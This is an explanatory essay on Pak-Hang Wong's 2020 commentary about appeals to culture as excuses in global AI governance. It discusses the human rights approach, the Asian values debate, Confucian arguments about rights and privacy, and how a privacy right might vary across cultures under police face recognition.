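# Pak-Hang Wong on cultural differences as excuses in global AI governance

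## Wong's paper and the human rights approach to AI

AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions people use to try to control how others build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it has to work across borders. A company may train a face recognition system in one country and sell it to the police in another, where people think about privacy differently from the engineers who built it. Anyone who proposes a single ethical standard for both countries needs a reply to the official or executive who objects that the standard belongs to another culture. This objection is an appeal to culture, a claim that local values exempt a practice from a norm that holds elsewhere.

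In a short commentary, *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discusses how actors in bad faith can cite culture to escape ethical demands on AI. Advocates of human rights had offered a remedy, though Wong thinks they did so without giving culture enough thought. He accepts the remedy but wants it improved.

### The author and the commentary

Wong received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Twente in the Netherlands in 2012 and then held research posts in Britain, Hong Kong and Germany. According to GOTOpia's *Pak-Hang Wong*, he joined the Ethics in Information Technology group at the University of Hamburg in 2017. He wrote the commentary there. He worked in industry as an AI and data ethics practitioner between 2020 and 2023, according to INSEIT's *Wong Pak-Hang*, a profile by an information ethics society whose board he sits on. He now teaches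 at Hong Kong Baptist University.

Much of his work listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, concerns the Confucian ethics of technology, which judges technologies by Confucian ideas, whereas most philosophers in the field draw on European and American philosophy. In "Confucian Social Media: An Oxymoron?" (2013), Wong argued that foreign critics who attack China's internet policy in the name of liberal values ought to reconsider if the Chinese internet rests on Confucian values that differ from liberal ones. In "Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology" (2020), he criticized earlier Confucian treatments of technology for paying too little attention to *li*, or ritual, which he regards as central to Confucian ethics. *Harmonious Technology*, a book he edited with Tom Wang, followed in 2021. Although the title of his later commentary uses the word "excuses", Wong does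 not treat every appeal to culture as an excuse, since he had already argued in the 2013 article that a real difference in values could change the verdict on a policy.

The commentary runs to eleven pages in the December 2020 issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. The University of Hamburg had announced the open-access version on 11 August. The commentary belongs to a special issue on intercultural digital ethics, which studies ethical questions about digital technology from several cultural perspectives. Aggarwal (2020), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics*, traces the issue to a symposium that the Digital Ethics Lab of the Oxford Internet Institute organised at Exeter College, Oxford, in December 2019. The organisers had asked, among other things, whether rules for digital technology could be designed to fit the values of different cultures and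 still harmonise internationally. Aggarwal criticised the existing debate as dominated by "Western" perspectives, with the risk that technologies would do harm or fail to win acceptance where their built-in values conflicted with their users' values.

In the same issue as Wong's paper, Charles Ess defended a form of ethical pluralism, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues examined what hinders cooperation on AI between East Asia and the West. Others wrote from the perspective of Islamic thought, theories of race and colonialism, or the Chinese and Japanese idea of harmony. The contributors who wrote about harmony drew on a 2012 article by Wong.

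### Human rights as a standard for AI

In the same period, AI ethics mostly took the form of voluntary principles. In *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*, Wong and Simon (2020) described many initiatives meant to secure the benefits of AI and avoid its harms. Supporters of the human rights approach to AI governance use international human rights, which predate these principles, as the common standard for judging and regulating AI.

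The human rights approach to AI draws mainly on three texts. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the first, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 1948. Its thirty articles include a right to privacy, a ban on torture and a guarantee of free expression, but it is not a treaty. Two covenants of 1966 turned most of its contents into legal duties for the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers areas such as fair trial, privacy and peaceful assembly, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health and education. The Declaration and the second covenant also protect culture itself, as Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues point out in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025). In a dispute about AI, culture can therefore be something a right protects, as well as a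 reason someone gives for being exempt from a right.

If police use face recognition on a crowd of demonstrators, the relevant right is peaceful assembly, under Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Chatham House, a London policy institute that argued at length for the human rights approach in 2023, describes how the UN Human Rights Committee would assess such a case. The Committee would first ask whether anyone interfered with the right. If so, it would ask whether the interference was lawful, and then whether it was necessary for, and proportionate to, one of the aims listed in the article, such as public safety. A guideline that only requires developers to respect autonomy doesn't include these steps. Chatham House doesn't expect the approach to produce a blanket ban. Human rights law would weigh against a system that captures and keeps the faces of masses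 of people without regard for their rights, but might allow a constrained system justified by good security reasons.

Early advocates made larger claims. Latonero (2018), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, called human rights a "North Star" for AI, a guide to upholding the worth of every individual "regardless of country or jurisdiction". Donahoe and Metzger (2019) discussed the subject in the *Journal of Democracy*, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Chatham House paper gives the fullest reasons for preferring human rights to ethics principles. It points out that ethics is a branch of philosophy with many versions, so companies can choose the one that suits them. Some have been accused of "ethics-washing", displaying principles for the sake of reputation. No court awards a remedy because a firm broke its own ethics code, whereas human rights are backed by courts, UN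 review bodies and decades of case law. Every state is party to at least some of the core treaties. Companies are not parties, but under guiding principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, they too have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate.

Despite these advantages, the approach had not become dominant. Many sets of AI principles omit human rights. According to Chatham House, only about 15 per cent of those that mention human rights use them as a framework.

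The argument from wide ratification is also weaker than it looks, because states that have joined some treaties may not have joined the ones that matter for AI. The United States signed the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 1977 but has never ratified it. China has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which it signed in 1998 and which protects privacy, the value that Wong uses as an example.

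Another doubt about the human rights approach concerns enforcement. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues that none of the three major regulatory regimes for AI genuinely serves human rights. He says that to do so, a regime must, among other things, be able in practice to make and enforce rules for the main developers and deployers. Declaring rights does not create that ability. Cansu Canca objects in *AI & Global Governance* (2019) that replacing "ethics" with the Universal Declaration is a shortcut that leaves the problem unsolved. Chatham House partly concedes this, since it calls human rights a baseline to which people may add further ethical rules.

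### The UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe convention

Since Wong's commentary appeared, two international instruments have incorporated the human rights approach to AI. One is the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. The first value it lists is respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity.

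The other instrument is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Parties commit to keeping activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Irish Tech News listed the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel among the first signatories. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories.

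According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it counts only towards the five. In June 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed no date of entry into force. On its web page *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, current in October 2026, the Council of Europe calls the convention the first internationally binding legal text on AI. "Binding" describes the type of text, but a state that has only signed the convention does not yet have to meet its requirements.

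China, India and Indonesia have not signed the treaty, so it is poor evidence that there is already agreement across cultures on a human rights standard for AI, even if the standard is sound.

### Wong's thesis

Wong warns that cultural differences may enable "malignant actors" to disregard important ethical values, or even to justify violating them, by deferring to the local culture. Such actors can say that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it upholds a conflicting one, such as the view that state intervention is good. The human rights approach is one response, since its supporters intend it as a universal framework that institutions can enforce everywhere. But they have so far neglected the challenge from cultural differences or left cultural diversity out of their work, which Wong finds surprising because human rights theorists recognised the importance of cultural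 pluralism long ago. Because of this neglect, the approach may not apply straightforwardly in "non-Western" contexts, and critics may call it philosophically incomplete until it accounts for the role of culture or explains why culture has none. Wong concludes that cultural values are essential to the approach for "both philosophical and instrumental reasons", roughly, for its justification and its success in practice.

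The remark about culture having no role means that even an advocate who thinks culture should make no difference must argue for that view. The argument is particularly necessary after the 1990s dispute over "Asian values", when several Asian governments argued that their societies rank community, order and development above some individual rights.

The neglect was not quite as general as Wong says. Nathalie Smuha, who defends a human rights approach to AI, considered and rejected the complaint that human rights are too Western and too individualistic. Smuha's defence does not fully answer Wong's criticism, because showing that rights are not merely Western leaves open how a court or regulator should treat a cultural claim. Later advocates did address the matter. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) lists cultural relativism among the objections to its proposal, and answers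 that human rights may supply a baseline, recognised across cultures, on which people can build for particular communities. Wong returned to the subject in *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), a handbook chapter on the limits of human rights approaches where local norms differ. He offers potential responses and lists open questions.

### Relativism, universalism and pluralism

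Disputes of this kind often go wrong because people use "cultural difference" for several distinct ideas. One is the observation that customs differ, which nobody denies. Another is cultural relativism, the much stronger thesis that moral standards hold only relative to a culture. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, the American philosopher James Rachels retells the usual illustration, which is an ancient one. The Callatians, a people of India, ate the bodies of their dead fathers, while the Greeks burned theirs. For a relativist, eating the dead was right among the Callatians and wrong among the Greeks, and it makes no sense to ask which people was correct. Rachels objected that this conclusion does not follow from the difference in customs, just as disagreement about the shape of the earth does not mean that it has no shape.

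Universalism is the view that some moral standards hold for everyone, whatever the local custom. The ban on torture is the standard example. A jailer who tortures a prisoner does wrong even where most people approve, and human rights law gives governments no discretion to allow torture.

Ethical pluralists hold that cultures can share some norms while interpreting or justifying them differently. For example, *Glocalization of bioethics* recounts Rachels's argument that the Callatians and the Greeks would both have given respect for the dead as the reason for their customs, though they differed over how to show it. Something similar may be true of privacy. In the same special issue as Wong's commentary, Urbano Reviglio and Rogers Alunge drew on Ubuntu, a communitarian philosophy of sub-Saharan Africa, to describe privacy in terms of relationships, whereas Western accounts usually start from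 the individual. They offered a different account of privacy but did not say that Africans can do without it.

The bad-faith actor in Wong's first example relies on a view closer to relativism than to pluralism. "Our culture does not value privacy" excuses a surveillance system only if a culture's values determine what its members are owed. Pluralism does not support this excuse, because a pluralist still has to name the norm that the cultures share and show that the local practice is a way of honouring it. Wong's keywords for the commentary include both "ethical pluralism" and "universal human interests", a combination that does not fit relativism.

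## How to tell whether an appeal to Confucian or Asian values is an excuse

Wong describes two forms of the appeal to culture, and they need different replies. An official who says that the local culture does not value privacy implies that a surveillance system wrongs nobody, because it takes away nothing that people there care about. An official who cites a conflicting value can admit that people care about privacy and still maintain that the state's work comes first. Evidence that local people resent surveillance would refute the first claim but not the second.

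### Excuses and justifications

Philosophers distinguish excuses from justifications, largely following J. L. Austin. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that an act was wrong but denies some or all of the blame, as a driver might after hitting a pedestrian during a sudden heart attack. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong, as a neighbour might after breaking a window to rescue a child from a fire.

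By this standard, both of Wong's forms are justifications, and Wong himself uses the word "justify" in the abstract of *Cultural Differences as Excuses*. The title makes better sense if "excuse" has its everyday meaning of a pretext. A company would be offering a cultural excuse in the strict sense if it said that its engineers had never learned to think about privacy and so did not notice the harm they were doing. That could lessen the blame for what they did, but it would give the company no reason to keep the system running. People who cite culture usually want to keep the system, so they need a justification.

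A justification offered in bad faith may still work, since a minister who cares nothing for Confucius may describe Confucian teaching correctly. Sincere believers may also get the teaching wrong. It is usually easier to examine what someone claims about Confucian teaching than their motive for claiming it.

### The Asian values debate

Governments and their critics argued over claims of this kind in the 1990s. In 1991 the Chinese government stated in a white paper that countries understand and practise human rights differently because their history, culture and economies differ. In the same year Singapore's government described an emphasis on community as a key to the country's survival. The argument reached the United Nations in 1993, at its world conference on human rights in Vienna, the first in 25 years.

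Asian and Pacific governments met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April to prepare for Vienna. In the *Bangkok Declaration* (1993) they accepted that human rights are "universal in nature", but added that the world must consider them in light of "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. They also wrote that "no violation of human rights can be justified", so the text is awkward to cite in defence of a violation. Pat Walsh, who attended for an Australian aid organisation, called the declaration "a catalogue of qualifications and escape clauses" in his *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (1993).

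Some officials went further in their spoken remarks. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen quotes several of them in a lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). Singapore's foreign minister warned at Vienna that universalism could do harm if people used it to "deny or mask the reality of diversity". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that individuals must put the state's rights before their own.

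The *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) repeats the Bangkok wording about particularities and backgrounds, but as a concession instead of the main point, which is now universality. States agreed to bear particularities in mind but accepted a duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". The governments that wanted the text to mention culture therefore succeeded, but they gained no exemption from this duty. States also agreed that no government may cite a lack of development to justify curtailing rights.

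In *“Asian Values” and the Universality of Human Rights*, Xiaorong Li, a philosopher then at the University of Maryland, reduced the official position to four claims: that rights belong to the particular cultures in which they arose, that the community takes precedence over the individual, that social and economic rights take precedence over civil and political ones, and that a state's treatment of rights is a matter for that state alone. Li answered the first three. Sen addressed the fourth, arguing that people hold human rights as human beings and not as citizens, so a foreigner who wants to help a persecuted person does not need the persecuting government's permission.

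### Four tests

The following tests come from this debate and not from Wong. Neither Li nor Sen set them out as a list, but their replies, and those of Asian campaigners, keep returning to the same four questions:

1. Is the claim true of the people concerned?
2. Who speaks for them?
3. Does the tradition, read as a whole, support the claim?
4. Does holding the value justify the practice?

Surveys can partly test whether the claim is true. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) describes how Donald Emmerson, a specialist on Southeast Asia, used the 1990 World Values Survey to compare China, India, Japan and South Korea with eighteen Western countries. Emmerson tentatively found that the Asian respondents gave "somewhat higher priority to order" and somewhat lower priority to participation and freedom. He admitted that the samples might not be representative,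 that people might have hidden their real views, and that "order" might not mean the same thing in every language. Other scholars objected that the survey made people rank goods they may want together, such as free speech and lower prices. Even at face value, the result is a difference of degree, which gives some support to the claim that Asians rank order higher but none to the claim that they do not value freedom. Sen would add that about 60 per cent of humanity lives in Asia, so an average over the continent is a poor guide to any particular population.

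The question of who speaks for Asia arose at Bangkok itself. Some 240 people from 110 non-governmental organisations in the region met there just before the governments did. They declared that universal human rights standards "are rooted in many cultures" and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that detract from them. The governments also disagreed among themselves. Walsh reports that Japan refused to regard concern about grave violations as interference, and that Thailand and the Philippines took a more liberal line than most. In a 1998 charter, *Our Common Humanity*, Asian campaigners dismissed theories of Asian values as "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Xiaorong Li explains that officials come to speak for everyone by equating the community with the state, and the state with the present regime, so that criticism of the regime looks like an attack on the community. But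 voluntary associations are communities too, and a government that dissolves one in the name of community destroys it.

Appeals to a tradition as a whole usually go wrong by quoting it selectively. Sen points out that Confucius, when asked how to serve a prince, answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." Confucius also held that a father and son should cover up for each other when one of them steals a sheep, so loyalty to family and obedience to the state, two supposed pillars of Asian values, can conflict. Sen adds that Confucianism is not the only tradition even in China, where Buddhism also has a long history, and that the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts on tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC. He argues that older Asian and Western writings both contain parts of the modern idea of liberty, along with much that is hostile to it, and he doesn't claim that Confucius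 was a democrat. This is enough to defeat the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but showing that Confucianism supports a modern list of rights takes a further argument.

The last question, about justification, remains even when the other answers favour the government. Even if people rank prosperity above political freedom, it doesn't follow that repression makes them prosperous. Sen found no real support in statistical studies for a conflict between political rights and growth, and he observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Xiaorong Li called the choice between food and freedom a false dilemma, since an authoritarian government can both repress and starve the poor. Li also separated a state's right to develop its economy from the economic rights of poor people, who may gain nothing from national growth. Judging whether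 a norm suits a society by where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and the governments did not apply this reasoning to capitalist markets, which they had adopted without complaint.

A relativist could accept most of this procedure, because one can ask whether people hold a value, who speaks for them and what their tradition contains without using a standard from outside their culture. Judging whether a practice is justified does require such a standard, at least when the value is real and the practice serves it. Li replies that people from different cultures already argue about rights and start from some shared beliefs, such as the wrongness of slavery and genocide. If the idea of human rights survives that scrutiny, Li considers it valid for everyone, though always open to revision. Someone who rejects this reply can still reject the many appeals to culture that misdescribe the culture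 in question.

### Do Chinese users care less about privacy?

In March 2018 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a forum in Beijing that Chinese people are less sensitive about privacy and are often willing to trade it for convenience, safety or efficiency. Many Chinese internet users reacted angrily.

Their anger counts against the strong claim that Chinese culture lacks the value of privacy. Wong gives further evidence in *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (2021), which discusses the Health Code, a set of phone apps that rated people's risk of carrying COVID-19. Some observers attributed the apps' wide use to coercion or to Chinese indifference to privacy. Wong replies that people in China do care about privacy, citing their protests against attempts to use the Health Code for other purposes. Neither the anger nor the protests disprove the weaker claim that people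 in China care less about privacy than people elsewhere, because neither shows how many people object, or how strongly compared with Germans or Americans. Only comparative surveys could show that, and they would face all the difficulties Emmerson listed. Download figures are poor evidence either way, especially for an app whose rating could restrict its user's movements.

Robin Li is also a poor spokesman for Chinese users, because his company gains from collecting their data and they had not chosen him to represent them. China's own legislature passed a Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, that requires anyone who handles personal information to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent. It covers state bodies too, with exceptions. The law is strong evidence against any Chinese official who says that privacy is a foreign concern with no place in the culture.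 It is weak evidence of what ordinary people feel, because a government can pass such a law for many reasons, including control over its technology companies.

The Confucian tradition gives little support for dismissing privacy. Wong cites recent work by Nicolas Berberich and colleagues, who derive a principle of "tactful privacy" from the idea of harmony, under which designers should ask which information a system ought not to request, record or share. In the story of the stolen sheep, which is about loyalty rather than data, Confucius also praises people who keep a family matter from the authorities.

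Even if a good survey found Chinese users much more willing than others to give up privacy for convenience, Robin Li's remark would justify very little. People can only trade what they have, so a company that speaks of a trade has conceded that privacy is worth something to its users and is theirs to give away. The remark therefore supports asking users for their data, but not taking it from anyone who refuses or hasn't agreed, even if most people would agree. Users who let a search engine use their data in return for better results also haven't agreed to let the police use it. The remark might still support a modest claim that default settings or consent forms could reasonably differ between countries, which is a question of how much variation a right to privacy permits.

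### Wong's Confucian case for an active state

An appeal to Confucian values is harder to judge when it comes from a philosopher working in good faith from Confucian texts than when it comes from a company chief defending his business. In the same article, Wong asks whether Confucian philosophy can support a government and technology sector that set out to do good with AI, which liberal critics distrust. He starts from the slogan "Tech for Good", which the Chinese company Tencent adopted in November 2019. He sees the same ambition in Chinese AI principles that mention well-being and harmony, whereas he thinks European governance concentrates on rights.

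Google, Microsoft and Facebook have run similar programmes under the name "AI for social good", and Wong discusses two criticisms of them. The first is that nobody has said what the good is. Ben Green complains that computer scientists neglect to ask who gains from a project, who loses and who should decide, and Jared Moore adds that vague talk of the good can hide politics. The second is that such programmes treat social problems as technical ones. Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed seven safeguards, including consulting the people a project will affect. Wong thinks consultation helps but cannot produce a stable idea of the good in a liberal society, where people reasonably disagree about what makes life valuable.

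Wong argues that Confucians do not leave the good to private choice in this way. Their concept of *dao*, the Way, defines both a flourishing life and the right means of reaching it, so a good end does not excuse wrong means. They also value harmony, which Wong understands as a continuing adjustment between people, society and technology that should enrich everyone involved. Harmony does not require complete agreement, but it rules out unprincipled compromise. Their ideal society is *datong*, or Grand Union, described in a chapter of the ancient *Book of Rites*. Its people choose rulers for their virtue and ability, and care for other people's parents and children as well as their own. Wong derives three conditions for AI from this ideal. A project must serve the general public rather than particular groups, be motivated by care for all, and change people and society so that the problem it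 addresses stops arising.

Wong calls his argument "philosophical but not empirical" and denies that he is attributing Confucian motives to the Chinese government or Confucian values to the Chinese public. The article therefore cannot fail the test of truth, but an official who cited it to defend an actual system would still need separate evidence that the people living under it share these values.

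The question of who speaks is a bigger problem for the argument. Wong writes in his own name and has no surveillance system to defend. But *dao* settles what is good only for people who accept it, and China has Buddhists, Muslims, Christians and liberals as well as Confucians. The disagreement that Wong regards as a feature of liberal societies exists in China too, whether or not its institutions allow for it. Harmony, as he describes it, could accommodate some of this disagreement because it calls for continuous negotiation, but he does not say who would take part or who would make the final decision.

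Wong reads the tradition selectively, as anyone making constructive use of an old text must. The passage on *datong* also assigns men their work and women their homes, and Wong quotes this part but leaves it out of his conditions. The omission is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can hardly object when another Confucian leaves out deference to rulers.

The article does best on justification, because Wong applies his three conditions to a real system, the Health Code, and does not simply conclude that it meets them. The Health Code could satisfy the demand to serve the public only if it had adequate protection against "mission creep", the use of a tool beyond its original purpose. To show that it rested on care, its operators would have to be open about their reasons and about how it worked. Wong leaves undecided whether it made people more trusting or less. These conditions would make a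 poor pretext, because someone who invokes Confucian values to protect a practice has no use for conditions that the practice might fail. The article offers no remedy for the individual, however. A person whom the app wrongly marks red can object that the system is not harmonious, but the article identifies nobody in particular to whom they could complain.

### Confucian limits on rulers and Chan's case for rights

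Some Confucians have tried to supply such a remedy. The tradition has always had standards for rulers, and Sen quotes Confucius's advice to act boldly and speak softly when the state "has lost the way". But these standards do not by themselves give subjects rights. In *作为“备用机制”的儒家权利* ("Confucian rights as a fallback apparatus"), Justin Tiwald argues that the classical Confucians did not think ordinary people could press claims on their own behalf or overthrow a tyrant directly. They reserved resistance mainly for nobles of the highest rank, such as Tang and Wu, who founded dynasties.

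The political philosopher Joseph Chan goes further than the classical texts in his book *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014). He thinks people in a good Confucian society would rely on virtue and mutual care, and would not need to insist on their rights. Since real societies fall short of this, people need rights as a "fallback apparatus" that protects the vulnerable when virtue fails. Chenyang Li, another philosopher of Confucianism, sets out Chan's argument in *Education as a Human Right* (2017) and compares it to a story in which Confucius, as minister of justice, established penal laws and never had to use them. The story illustrates the ideal of having laws without needing to use them, though Li doubts that the record is reliable.

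Chan wants a short list of human rights that includes freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest, a fair trial, equality before the law, and freedom of assembly and association. He leaves out social and economic rights, partly because courts cannot easily enforce them and partly because Confucianism already has ample resources for looking after people's material needs. Confucianism has traditionally given rulers too much power, which civil and political rights correct. Chan also notes that the classical thinkers blamed severe poverty and famine mainly on corrupt and despotic government. The governments that appealed to Asian culture in the 1990s ranked economic rights above political ones, but Chan reaches nearly the opposite ranking from Confucianism, the most influential tradition in East Asia.

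Chan's reading has to be tested in the same way as theirs. Chenyang Li accepts the idea of rights as a fallback but complains that Chan's list of rights has everything to do with liberalism and little to do with Confucianism. The list omits education, which Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi all considered fundamental to a good society, and which Li thinks meets Chan's own criteria for a human right. Tiwald reports that Craig Ihara and Roger Ames take the fallback idea as proof of how far Confucianism is from mainstream liberalism, since liberals don't treat rights as a last resort. The reviewer of Chan's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts a readiness to defer to authority among the virtues in Chan's Confucian idea of the good. An official could quote that as easily as a dissident could quote the advice to tell the prince the truth.

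Chan's case is therefore weak as an account of what the ancient Confucians believed about ordinary people's rights, but stronger as an argument about what Confucians today have reason to accept. Despite his doubts about the classical texts, Tiwald suggests that a Confucian state may have no more effective way to achieve social harmony than to recognise its people's claims in its institutions. Privacy is not among the rights that Chenyang Li reports from Chan's list, but it could qualify in the way Li thinks education does, because a government that abuses personal data can do serious harm and a law can forbid the abuse. A Confucian who accepted this could still hope that officials would correct a false red code out of care for the person it confined, but that person would have a right to make them correct it if they did not.

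## How a human rights standard can take account of culture

Chan and Tiwald start from Confucian ideas and work towards rights. An advocate of the human rights approach to AI already has a list of rights, and has to decide what difference Confucian values, or anyone else's, should make to it. Wong thinks advocates cannot leave this undecided. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advocates offer human rights as a standard for AI that holds everywhere and that institutions can enforce everywhere.
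2. Cultures differ in ways that may affect what a right requires and whether people accept it.
3. Anyone who proposes a standard for everywhere must therefore explain what role culture plays in it, or why culture plays none.
4. Advocates of the human rights approach have so far done neither.
5. The approach is therefore incomplete as it stands.

Wong only implies the demand for an explanation in the abstract of *Cultural Differences as Excuses*, but the argument depends on it, because silence about culture is a gap only if culture needs to be addressed.

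The conclusion is modest, since an incomplete approach may still be right about every item on its list. A strict universalist can meet the demand for an explanation without giving culture any role. She might argue that people everywhere are in danger when the police can identify every face at a protest, and that this danger gives them a claim to protection whatever their neighbours believe. Even if she is wrong, she has offered an explanation. Wong's stronger claim, that the approach has to consider cultural values for both philosophical and instrumental reasons, needs more support than the five steps provide.

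### Philosophical and instrumental reasons

On the most natural reading, the philosophical reasons are about what grounds a right and how to interpret it, and the instrumental reasons are about whether people will accept and apply it.

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a UNESCO meeting at which someone marvelled that people from such different cultures had agreed on a list of human rights. A delegate replied that they did agree, but "on condition that no one asks us why". Corrigan and Cokelet (2024), in *Normative Agency and Cross-Cultural Human Rights in East Asia*, retell the story to show the limits of this kind of agreement. People who share a list but no reasons for it have trouble settling which rights belong on it, what each one covers and which should give way in a conflict. For instance, two governments may both accept a right to privacy but disagree about whether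 it protects a person's face in a public street. To resolve this, they have to ask what privacy is for, and people in different cultures may answer differently.

On the practical side, *Neuroethics and AI ethics* warns that a framework written as if everyone shared one culture may hide differences that later determine whether it works. Some communities may also see the pressure for consensus as a form of colonialism. Coeckelbergh (2025) notes that governments that share this view may block enforcement.

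These are good reasons to consult people, translate carefully and introduce a rule gradually, but poor reasons to change what a right protects. A regulator could make a privacy law acceptable to interior ministries by exempting the police, but the law would then be useless against police surveillance. An advocate who adjusts rights only to win acceptance also concedes the most to whoever refuses most stubbornly, which helps the bad-faith actors Wong worries about. The case for letting culture affect the content of a right therefore has to rest on the philosophical reasons.

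### Universal human interests and human dignity

Wong's keywords include two common candidates for the ground of human rights, "universal human interests" and "human dignity". *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* mentions both, along with respect for autonomy, and adds that any ground must be strong enough to impose a duty on other people.

Freedom from pain is an interest of this kind. Corrigan and Cokelet suggest, following the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, that the right against torture may rest partly on it. Culture makes little difference to this interest, since even people who accept pain for religious reasons do not want a jailer to inflict it. Culture matters more for privacy. People everywhere have some interest in limiting what strangers know about them, but which facts can hurt them varies from place to place. A camera that recognises a man leaving a gay bar may cause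 him no trouble in one city and put him in prison in another. Protecting this shared interest properly therefore requires local knowledge.

The first difficulty with dignity is what the word means. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) count six appearances of "dignity" in the European Union's AI Act, which treats it as both a value and a right but never defines it. Writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for elderly people. Rueda and colleagues distinguish status dignity, which varies with a person's rank, manners or merit, from intrinsic dignity, which every human being has and cannot lose. Critics who say that AI threatens intrinsic dignity therefore seem to contradict themselves. They probably mean that someone treats people as if they had none.

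The distinction matters across cultures because some Confucian philosophers think a person earns dignity through long moral effort. An official who held this view could sign a declaration on dignity and then give model citizens more protection from surveillance than troublemakers. Other Confucians, usually drawing on Mencius, attribute dignity to everyone because everyone has the potential for virtue, which rules out such a ranking.

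Rueda and colleagues note that dignity has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity and that cultures interpret it differently. They recommend using the most concrete argument available. Someone who objects to face recognition could say that it misidentifies people or frightens them away from protests, and leave dignity out. This is good advice for a dispute about a particular system, but dignity may still be useful as a foundation if somebody explains what it consists in.

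### Normative agency in East Asia

The philosopher James Griffin tried to develop a human rights standard that takes account of culture in *On Human Rights* (2008). He based dignity on "normative agency", the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. This capacity doesn't require a life plan, only some ideas about what makes a life better or worse. Griffin derived three basic rights from it: autonomy to form one's own view of a good life, a minimum of education and resources to act on that view, and liberty to do so without being forcibly stopped. How much each right requires of others depends on what he called "practicalities", general facts about human nature and societies, such as people's attachment to their own families and causes.

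Griffin admitted that this ideal came from the West. He expected it to spread, and preferred to rely on that rather than look for a separate justification in each culture. Corrigan and Cokelet keep normative agency as one important ground of human rights among several, but argue that there is more than one legitimate way to understand it. Confucians, for example, regard mentors, ritual and deference to tradition as helping people to think for themselves, so an East Asian account of autonomy might leave more room for guidance. Corrigan and Cokelet also suggest drawing on the Daoist thinker Zhuangzi, whom one scholar calls the only theorist of personal freedom in the ancient Chinese canon. They describe these suggestions as speculative.

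One example is the right to periodic holidays with pay in the Universal Declaration. Griffin called its inclusion a blunder, because people can choose and pursue a life without paid holidays. Corrigan and Cokelet reply that the right may be well grounded in East Asia if family life is central to what people there consider worthwhile and holidays protect time for it. The example is less distinctively East Asian than they suggest, since European Union law guarantees workers at least four weeks of paid leave, but it shows how a right could be justified in one place and not in another.

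Their treatment of women's work is more troubling. They reject basing human rights on the Confucian capacity for virtue, partly because a woman forbidden to work as an artist could still be a virtuous wife and mother, and so would have no complaint under that approach. They say the same of education, since people can become virtuous without formal schooling, though Chenyang Li, who wants education on a Confucian list of rights, would presumably disagree. Later they suggest that protecting women's agency in East Asia might depend less on a right to work and more on a right to fulfil family roles, if that is what women there value. But a woman who wants to be an artist needs the right to work even if most women around her don't want careers. What most people value can justify adding protections, such as family leave, but not removing one that someone still needs.

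Griffin would also have objected that if each culture interprets the basis of rights for itself, countries may end up agreeing only on the names of rights. Corrigan and Cokelet answer that regional human rights systems already manage such differences. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, for instance, gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including a people's right to dispose of its natural resources. Corrigan and Cokelet propose a similar system for East Asia, still guided by the Universal Declaration. This would meet Griffin's objection only if the system included a body that could tell a government its interpretation was wrong.

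### A right to privacy under face recognition

Corrigan and Cokelet compare their proposal to the work of Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist who defends what he calls the "relative universality" of human rights. He thinks human rights are universal now in a limited sense, because nearly all states accept them and because modern states and markets threaten people in similar ways everywhere, but he does not claim that every past culture had the idea. He separates three levels at which people can agree or differ. The concept is the general statement of a right, as in the Universal Declaration. A conception interprets the concept by defining what people are entitled to and the limits of that entitlement. An implementation puts a conception into practice through particular laws and institutions. Cultures have little room to differ over the concept, more over the conception and most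 over the implementation.

Donnelly's levels help to sort local rules about police use of face recognition, a case he did not discuss.

| Level | Variation compatible with a right to privacy | Variation that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | None: everyone has a claim against arbitrary intrusion | "People here have no claim to privacy", or one minority has none |
| Conception | A family has a say, as well as the person whose face it is | A family or community leader can consent for an adult who refuses |
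| Implementation | A judge approves searches in one country, an independent commissioner in another | The police approve their own searches, and nobody hears complaints |

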